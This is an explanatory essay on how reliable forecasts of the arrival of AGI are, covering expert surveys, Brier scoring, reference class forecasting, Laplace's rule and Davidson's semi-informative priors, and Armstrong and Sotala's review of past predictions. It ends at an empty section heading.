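# How reliable base rates, expert surveys and published estimates are for forecasting when advanced AI arrives

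## What a date estimate says and how it can be checked

AI timeline forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will match or exceed human abilities. Their usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most cognitive work, although they define it in many ways. They survey AI researchers, pool many people's guesses on prediction platforms, mathematically model computing power and research effort, or compare AI with the history of earlier technologies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models had all moved earlier over the previous five years.

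The dates are still far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answer from a standing panel of experts was 2050 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A SAR is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

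Part of the distance between 2027 and 2050 is disagreement about the world. Part of it comes from what each date stands for.

### One distribution, several dates

When forecasters name a year for an event, they are usually summarising a probability distribution rather than predicting that the event will happen in that exact year. The distribution spreads probability over all the years in which the event could happen and leaves some for the possibility that it never does.

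| Period | Chance that the event happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 35% |
| 2035–2039 | 15% | 50% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% | 70% |
| 2050–2074 | 20% | 90% |
| 2075 or later, or never | 10% | |

This forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2029, a 50% chance by the end of 2039 (her median date), and a 90% chance by the end of 2074. All three dates come from the same set of beliefs. She gives each year from 2030 to 2034 a 5% chance, more than any year outside that range, so she could truthfully say that no year is more likely than 2032, even though her median is seven years later. She is also 95% sure that the event will not happen in 2032.

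The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere that compared the group's old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians, and so misreported how far its forecasts had moved. The median AGI date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The post also explains that running a model once with every input at its middle value can give a very different date from the median of many runs with inputs drawn at random.

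A median also moves later as time passes without the event, even if there is no other news. Suppose the event has not happened by the end of 2029. The invented forecaster rules out the first 10% of her probability, which leaves 90%. Half of that is 45%, so her new median is the date when her original forecast reaches 10 + 45 = 55%. That forecast reaches 50% at the end of 2039 and rises 2 points a year after that, so the new median is the middle of 2042, two and a half years later than the old one, though she made no mistake. Assuming that the event happens by a certain date moves the median earlier. If someone asks her for a date on the assumption that the event happens before 2075, she drops the last 10%, and her median moves to the spring of 2038. The expert panel's 2050 estimate has a condition of this kind.

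Real forecasts are at least as wide as the invented one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put ten of them, mostly from around 2020 to 2022, into this form, fitting a curve where a forecaster had given only a few points. Four of the ten show the range. "Biological anchors", by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computing power human-level AI needs and when a developer could afford it. "Semi-informative priors", by Tom Davidson, starts from the years of AI research that had passed without success. The other two are a 2022 survey of 738 researchers by the group AI Impacts and a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests.

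| Forecast | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Semi-informative priors | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 |
| Samotsvety | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

The last two medians are 16 years apart, but the distributions overlap for most of a century, so the two estimates do not clearly disagree. The date by which Samotsvety gave the event a 10% chance has passed without it happening. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

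### Which event the date is for

Epoch AI warned that its ten forecasts did not all concern the same event, and the same problem occurs throughout the field. Forecasters have used "AGI" to mean AI that does most economically valuable work, AI that does most jobs as well as a typical person, AI that beats the best professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks, or AI that automates AI research. The related term "transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

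Sarma and colleagues sort the targets by stage rather than by level of skill. The first stage, capability existence, comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, comes when people build the ability into widely used products and ways of working. The third, the onset of societal transformation, comes when effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. AI researchers mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

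The length of the gaps between stages is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment, which electric motors could not do, and they advise against assuming that the old gaps will hold.

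The two dates are for somewhat different events. The 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, a first-stage milestone that one company could reach in private. The 2050 date is for the expert panel's AGI, which has to be on sale and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. But definitions account for only a little of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, and that event is close to the panel's AGI. Timing explains some of the rest, since the panel answered in April and May 2026 and the AI Futures Project in November, after half a year of further evidence. The remaining gap reflects disagreement about how fast AI is moving.

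### Inside view and outside view

Such disagreements often come from the choice of evidence. *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other such teams had fared. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years.

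The team's first estimate was an inside view, a forecast from the details of the case itself, such as the chapters already written, the people and the plan. Fox's answer allowed an outside view, a forecast from similar past cases. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, the past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the current one. The 40% failure rate and the seven to ten years were the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that class. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. The meaning of "outside view" has since widened, according to LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, so the narrow sense needs stating.

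Kahneman says the outside view works if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. Fox could draw on several teams that had done nearly the same job, but human-level AI has no earlier arrivals to count. The forecaster must therefore decide whether AI resembles other ambitious research goals, other general-purpose technologies or past jumps in economic growth, and each choice gives a different base rate. In Epoch AI's collection, the models built on an outside view gave much later dates than most of those built on an inside view, as the rows for semi-informative priors and biological anchors show.

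Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in that one case a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. Judging a method or a forecaster takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Scoring a forecaster

The standard rule comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

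Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system reach a set score on a mathematics test by December? | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will a certain company release its next model before July? | 30% | no | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
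| Will a certain parliament pass an AI law this year? | 60% | no | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.16. The forecaster would have scored 0.25 by always answering 50%, and 0.22 by always answering one in three, the true base rate, so she did better than someone who knew only the base rate. If she had rounded her answers to 100%, 0% and 100%, she would have been right on two of the three questions but scored 0.33, the worst of the four results.

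Under this rule, a forecaster also expects her best score when she states what she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope of that expression with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. Brier wanted this property because earlier scoring systems had tempted forecasters to state probabilities they didn't believe.

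Brier's original scale counted both the gap for rain and the gap for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten real forecasts scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Today's version halves these scores to 0.095 and 0.21.

He also tested the forecasts' calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a set of 85 forecasts, rain came only about half the time when the forecasters had put its chance at 80% or more. The forecasters knew something about the weather, but they were overconfident. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated without showing which days are more likely to be wet.

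### A single event that has not happened

All of these checks need outcomes, and AGI has not yet arrived. Sarma and colleagues give the lack of resolved forecasts as the first reason nobody can measure calibration on this question. Even AGI's arrival would barely separate moderate forecasts, though it could discredit an extreme one. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less than even odds, while Lifland and colleagues call it likely. Suppose the two probabilities are 40% and 60%. If the event happens, it favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.5, which luck could easily produce. Against a forecast of 2%, the ratio would be 30. A forecaster with a median of 2050 may not have even one outcome to be checked against for decades.

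So the evidence on reliability has to be indirect. Probability theory determines how fast a forecaster should lose confidence as years pass without the event, as in the invented example, but not the probabilities she starts with. Old predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed are the closest thing to a track record, although the people who made them were looking at very different machines. Psychologists have tested how well people use advice and whether averaging their guesses helps, but they used questions with known answers, and errors about AGI may not follow the same pattern.

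Shorter-range forecasts about AI can be scored, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most of those from the previous 18 months predicted slower progress than occurred. How useful this is for judging estimates of arrival dates depends on how closely the two kinds of forecast are linked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. But someone can expect fast gains on benchmarks and a late arrival if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward human-level AI. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. A benchmark score that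 matched both their forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that researchers mostly study short-term forecasts because nobody wants to wait fifty years for a result. It names a single exception, a study of forecasts made twenty-five years ahead. It is also unclear whose skill carries over to long-range forecasts about AI. AI researchers know the field but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters, generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, are skilled forecasters but lack expertise in AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

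## Base-rate calculations for a technology that has not arrived

Forecasters who distrust detailed analyses, including their own, can start from base rates instead. The case for this comes from research on planning. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described a "planning fallacy": people underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky blamed the inside view, which is forecasting from the details of the case at hand. A builder going through her schedule sees that a late delivery, a strike and a month of storms are each unlikely. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 7% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is slightly less than half.

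People can believe that their predictions are usually unrealistic and still make optimistic forecasts for the task they are about to start (Buehler et al., 1994).

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to correct intuitive forecasts. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive guess, and then moves the guess toward the average. The less such guesses have correlated with outcomes in the past, the further the guess should move. Suppose novels of some type sell 10,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a manuscript she loves to sell 50,000. If her impressions have a correlation of 0.3 with sales, her best estimate is 10,000 + 0.3 × (50,000 − 10,000) = 22,000 copies. If they have no correlation with sales, her best estimate is 10,000 for every manuscript.

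They admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and they named problems it could not handle. Some forecasts, such as the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia, are "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases. They also said that long-range forecasting never has directly relevant data, because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future. A forecast of AGI has both problems.

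### Construction projects

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into reference class forecasting, a working method for large construction projects. He compared forecasts with actual results for transport projects. After adjustment for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Planners also expected about twice as many rail passengers as turned up. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg concluded that the forecasters were biased, because errors from poor data would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods got better. Some forecasters were optimistic, and some understated costs on purpose to win funding.

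In his method, the planner finds a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and places the new project in the distribution of their outcomes. For a rail line with a forecast cost of £1 billion, adding the average overrun raises the estimate to £1.45 billion, and the planner doesn't have to predict specific problems such as a flooded tunnel. In 2004 the UK's Department for Transport and Treasury decided to use the method in appraising large transport projects.

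The evidence that the method improves accuracy is weaker than its official backing suggests. Flyvbjerg cites psychological experiments, including one in which new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Other students, who were first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave an average rating 20% lower, though still too high. This reduction in students' overconfidence is weak evidence that the method improves forecasts for railways. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, asks whether the method has delivered what its advocates promised in Britain, since it was meant to correct honest mistakes and public projects also face political pressure. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, disputes its accuracy outright.

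Flyvbjerg could at least build forecasts that others could check, because many rail lines had opened with both a forecast cost and a final cost on record. Percentage overruns were comparable between cheap and expensive lines, and each new line was much like the previous ones. As more projects finished, the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* could compare new British and international cases.

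There are no completed AGI projects from which to calculate a base rate. Flyvbjerg warns that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. He thinks this difficulty seldom arises in practice, because most projects use well-known technology even when they are new to the people building them. That reasoning does not apply to AGI, which would be new to everyone.

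The planning fallacy also doesn't establish that published AGI dates are too early. It is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but most people who publish AGI dates are not building AGI, and most recent short-range forecasts about AI have underestimated the speed of progress. A forecaster therefore can't add a standard uplift to a published AGI date, as a British rail planner can to a budget.

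Kahneman and Tversky suggested that a forecaster without a reference class could compare a different quantity. Two new products may have nothing in common except that each ran over budget, but a forecaster can still compare their percentage overruns. For AGI, the comparable quantity might be how long people work on a very ambitious goal before they reach it.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson (2021) wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and three academics reviewed it. The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Once a year this person hears how much research effort and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson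 asks what probability that person should give, as of 2021, to AGI arriving by 2036.

The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes gives the same result.

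For AGI, each year is a trial, and the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 were all failures. With the two imaginary observations, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails, the chance in 2022 is 1/67, and so on down to 1/81 in 2036. The chance that all sixteen years fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

because every other number cancels. That leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects the figure. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so someone who applied it at the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and a more sensible starting probability also lowers the figure for 2036. The rule's answer also depends on the length of a trial, so the 91% becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Davidson's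 simplest example is a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but anyone who knows how long buildings usually last would expect far longer.

### Davidson's formula

Davidson keeps the trials and lets the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes:

- the first-trial probability *f*, the chance of success on the first trial;
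- the number of "virtual successes" *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to *f* as failures accumulate;
- the start date, from which failures begin to count;
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year.

After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*).

The formula comes from the same kind of imaginary record. The forecaster starts with *v* successes in *v*/*f* imaginary observations, a success rate of *f*. After *n* real failures the rate is *v*/(*v*/*f* + *n*), and dividing top and bottom by *v* gives the formula. Laplace's rule is the case where *f* = 1/2 and *v* = 1.

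Suppose a forecaster starts with *f* = 1/100 and then sees 100 years of failure. Her yearly chance of success falls to 1/110 if *v* = 10, to 1/200 if *v* = 1, and to 1/1,100 if *v* = 0.1. Davidson finds the first drop too small, because 100 failures in a row should be somewhat surprising to her, and the last much too large. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which also gives *f* a simple meaning, since *f* = 1/*N* then implies even odds of success within the first *N* − 1 trials.

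His central value for yearly trials is *f* = 1/300, with *v* = 1 and a 1956 start. The chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, and it falls to 1/379 by 2036. By the same cancelling, the chance that every year from 2021 through 2036 fails is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

The two calculations use the same history of AI, so the whole gap between 4% and 20% comes from *f*. Sixty-four failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 in Davidson's version, because those failures are weak evidence to someone who already expected a long wait. For the same reason, Davidson gives little weight to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. Lowering the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 1.5% requires *f* = 1/1,000, which amounts to having believed in 1956, before any failure, that AGI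 would probably take something like a thousand years.

The start date matters less than it seems to. With *f* = 1/300, moving it to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the 2036 figure only to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year as a full trial cuts the figure to 0.22%, but technology moved much more slowly in most of those years. Davidson gets about 3% when he gives the slower years less weight.

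### Where the first-trial probability comes from

So the result depends mostly on *f*, which Davidson chooses by looking at reference classes. The last column below gives the result of his formula for each value of *f*, with *v* = 1 and a 1956 start.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
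| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | about ten attempts, with less than half a success likely per decade | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | two in history | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | an open conjecture has a chance of about 1 in 170 of falling each year | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most informative class, but the list leaves out fields that never reached their goal. Those fields have no completion time to add to the median, so he lowers his cautious estimate to allow for this. The technologies of 2020 are a check on the method, which would be wrong if applying it to every ambitious project of the day implied a revolution every few years. The conjectures, which AI Impacts collected without selecting for difficulty, have the best data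 of the four classes, but he trusts them least because he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI.

Flyvbjerg was in the opposite situation, because the reference class with good data was also the right one. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

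An error in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise careful guide to the report, shows how much the forecast depends on this input. The guide gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability, but 4% is his result for 2036. Using 4% in the formula would give about 15% by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting each year as one trial gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that this definition gives the same answer as yearly trials for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year.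 At that rate there are roughly two and a half times as many trials each year as at 4.3%, and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

Under the other definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system to date. To set the first-trial probability here, Davidson has to convert between research and computing. He bases the conversion on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score 44-fold, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about 5.5 halvings, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing.

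The forecast then depends on how much computing developers will buy. Davidson assumes that the price of computing will fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the largest training run in 2036 will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With *f* starting from 1/300, the cheaper run gives a 7% chance by 2036 and the more expensive one 13%. He also tries estimates of the computing done by a human brain over a lifetime and by animal nervous systems over evolution. These start the count much later or give a higher first-trial probability, and with them his central figure for computing reaches 15%.

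To get an overall estimate, he gives 30% weight each to the versions that count trials by years, by research effort and by computing, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight toward the versions under which the failures up to 2020 were most likely. For each of his low and high estimates, he changes several inputs at once, all in the same direction.

| Estimate | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
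|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

Updating the weights on different values of *f* matters most for forecasters who started out optimistic. With equal initial weights on *f* = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% if the weights stay fixed and 5.4% if they are updated, because 64 failures count heavily against 1/10. The same updating means that someone who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise uses *f* = 1/10, would have to be 67% sure by 2020 that it is impossible. Davidson finds this absurd and takes it as a strong reason to keep *f* below 1/20.

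### Six more years without AGI

The yearly calculation changes only with the number of years without AGI, so it does not reflect research progress. By the end of 2026 there are 70 failures, so the chance for 2027 is 1/370. The chance that the ten years to 2036 all fail is 369/379, which leaves a 2.64% chance of AGI in that decade. At the end of 2020, the same formula gave 2.68% for the following decade. The forecast fell by 0.04 percentage points over those six years, and it would have fallen by the same amount if researchers had made no progress at all.

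The versions that count researchers and computing respond to events, but only to changes in spending and effort. Davidson reports that his overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. The drop is partly because fewer years remain, and partly because fast growth in computing adds many failed trials in the five years to 2025. If a burst of investment doesn't produce AGI, the model therefore gives each further increase a lower chance of producing it. A forecaster who saw the systems improve as investment grew might well conclude the opposite.

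Davidson also models AGI as several separate achievements that must all be in place. This model still leaves out partial progress, because the isolated observer cannot know how many achievements are done, so he conditions only on at least one being missing. When he holds the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, splitting AGI into 100 parts raises the yearly-trial figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%, whether 99 of the parts are finished or none are.

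Davidson calls his formula's output a prior, which a forecaster should then adjust for evidence about AI itself. In 2021 he thought that leaving out that evidence made his near-term numbers too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. He also says such a prior is not worth computing when there is a reliable measure of how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as there was for the number of transistors on a chip. Extrapolating that measure works better. Lifland and Erdil disagree about whether benchmarks are such a measure for AI. Davidson's formula can't help settle this, since both agree that AGI has not arrived.

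Davidson's method has not been tested on past technologies either. He would have liked to list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and see how well his method would have forecast them, but he left this for future work. His estimates, like Kahneman and Tversky's procedure in 1977, are reasoned suggestions with no track record.

### Which past cases count

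Davidson's four classes gave first-trial probabilities from 1/3,000 to 1/50, and the data don't show which class to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Kahneman and Tversky described a mild form of it using books. A new novel can be grouped with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data, but its members may be too different from one another for a useful comparison, and the narrowest may not include a result like the new book's.

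The reference classes for AGI are further apart. The economist Robin Hanson treats advanced AI as a possible next jump in the growth of the whole economy, after farming and industry, and measures the wait in doublings of economic output rather than in years. A model in Epoch AI's collection of forecasts builds on his work. It uses about two earlier jumps to estimate how many doublings will pass before the next one, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution of waiting times. It then needs a separate inside-view guess at the chance that AI will cause the jump. David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory* also works from the long history of growth, but Epoch AI left it out because it contains no explicit forecast for AI.

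Another model in the collection, which Epoch AI also classifies as outside-view, counts major insights in AI research since 1945 and estimates what share of the insights needed for advanced AI researchers already have. The table lists the three outside-view models with two inside-view models, biological anchors and one that forecasts when engineers could run a detailed simulation of a human brain.

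| Model | View | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | outside | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Growth jumps | outside | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| AI insights | outside | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Biological anchors | inside | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Brain simulation | inside | 1% | 25% | 88% |

The three outside-view models agree surprisingly closely given how little their evidence overlaps. But all three spread probability over very long waits, putting a large share centuries from now, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as three independent confirmations. Epoch AI names these long tails as the main reason for the gap between the outside-view and inside-view models, and suggests that they represent worlds in which AGI needs several breakthroughs nobody has yet foreseen. The inside-view models extrapolate inputs that people already understand, and they leave little room for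 a missing idea. How much room to leave is a disputed question about AI that a base rate built on two economic transitions or eleven successful technologies can't settle.

AI Impacts measured how quickly mathematical conjectures were resolved when human mathematicians did the work. AI systems now prove famous conjectures themselves, so the old rate no longer describes how long an open problem will last. If a forecaster updated the reference class with recent data, *f* would rise because AI had improved. The model would then include evidence about AI's abilities, which Davidson deliberately excluded.

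### What people mean by the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the phrase "outside view" had come to do more harm than good. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists what he had heard people call by that name, including using reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He puts Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class.

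Kokotajlo mainly worries that the other practices called "the outside view" gain credibility from reference-class forecasting, which has research behind it. A person who finds AGI too strange to take seriously can say that it is unlikely "on the outside view" and sound as though she had consulted data. Kokotajlo mentions Davidson's four classes as a proper use of the term, and he recommends that everyone else drop it and name the method they are using. He also thinks it is backwards to argue that forecasters must rely on outside views because AGI has never arrived, since the method would work far better with many past arrivals to count.

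The post credits the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with a stricter standard, under which a reference class needs a large sample of very similar cases and any other comparison is only an analogy. One way to apply this is to ask whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. A new British railway clearly belongs with earlier ones. AGI differs from mathematical conjectures more than they differ from one another, and the same is probably true for the eleven successful technologies. These analogies can still be useful, but the experiments and construction data behind the outside view give them very little support.

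A looser standard lets a forecaster choose the class that gives the answer she wants and present the result as the humble, data-driven view. Defenders of reference classes reply that other methods are just as easy to manipulate, since an inside-view modeller can choose which trend to extend or how much computing to assume. They add that the choice of class is at least visible, so critics can question it. I think this reply is stronger in Davidson's case, because he printed his four classes with his doubts about each and gave readers a tool for entering their own numbers.

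One reviewer of Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* called a permanent ban on the term too absolute and suggested asking people what they mean by it instead. Kokotajlo found this milder version sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer agreed that the label had made Hanson's growth argument sound stronger than it was, but kept the terms "outside view" and "inside view" for a distinction he still found useful, between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms.

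Forecasters often avoid relying on a single reference class by using several classes and models, weighting each by its relevance, and adjusting the result for anything important that they all miss. Davidson does this. It protects against one badly chosen class, but someone still has to choose the weights, and Kokotajlo denies that research on forecasting supports blending inside and outside views by intuition. Updating the weights automatically, as Davidson does, also assumes that one of the candidate models is right and that the evidence will show which one. If all of them are wrong in different ways, the update can concentrate the weight on the least bad one and discard what the others got right.

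Epoch AI's staff disagreed about how to weight the models, and their choices change the forecast considerably. On average, they gave biological anchors 50% of the weight and Davidson's model 28%, and the combined forecast had a median of 2089. But one of them gave Davidson's model half the weight and another gave it 8%. With the first person's weights, the models in the table give about a 26% chance of AGI by 2050, and with the second's, about 41%. Epoch AI also combined five forecasts made by judgement, without an explicit model, and got a median of 2045. That is earlier than the median of any model in the table, so the forecasters were relying on something that none of the models contained.

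## What past predictions of human-level AI can show

People published dates for human-level AI long before anyone modeled AI timelines, and some of those dates have passed. The best-known attempt to learn from them is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had built at the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wang and Potter searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities.

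Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given 50% likelihood if there was one, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some predictors mentioned only AI weaker or stronger than human level, and he left their dates unadjusted because the database had about equal numbers of each. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. A year in this dataset may therefore be the midpoint of a wide range, so the predictor wasn't necessarily wrong if that year passed without human-level AI.

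Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI. Studies find that expert judgement works best on repetitive problems with quick feedback, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out if they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which mainly takes money and labour, from progress by insight. Grind is fairly predictable, and even video games usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates. Insight is much harder to predict. They thought any date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem that was unsolved when they wrote, would need far larger error bars than a forecast of grind. Many predictors argued that AI would arrive when computers matched some property of the brain, such as its speed. This treats AI as pure grind, and most of them gave no reason to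 think that the necessary insights already existed.

The 95 predicted dates were scattered, often fifty years apart. The most common predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). Because the two groups' predictions were distributed in nearly the same way, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody had shown any expertise in predicting when AI would arrive.

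The old joke that AI is always twenty years away fits about a third of the predictions. A common explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a predictor's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will prove her wrong during her career. But an honest forecaster can also keep saying twenty years if she thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year and never revises that figure, because her median date will always be twenty years away. She should lower the figure as years pass without AI arriving, as Davidson's formula does, unless other evidence raises it.

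### The mislabelled column

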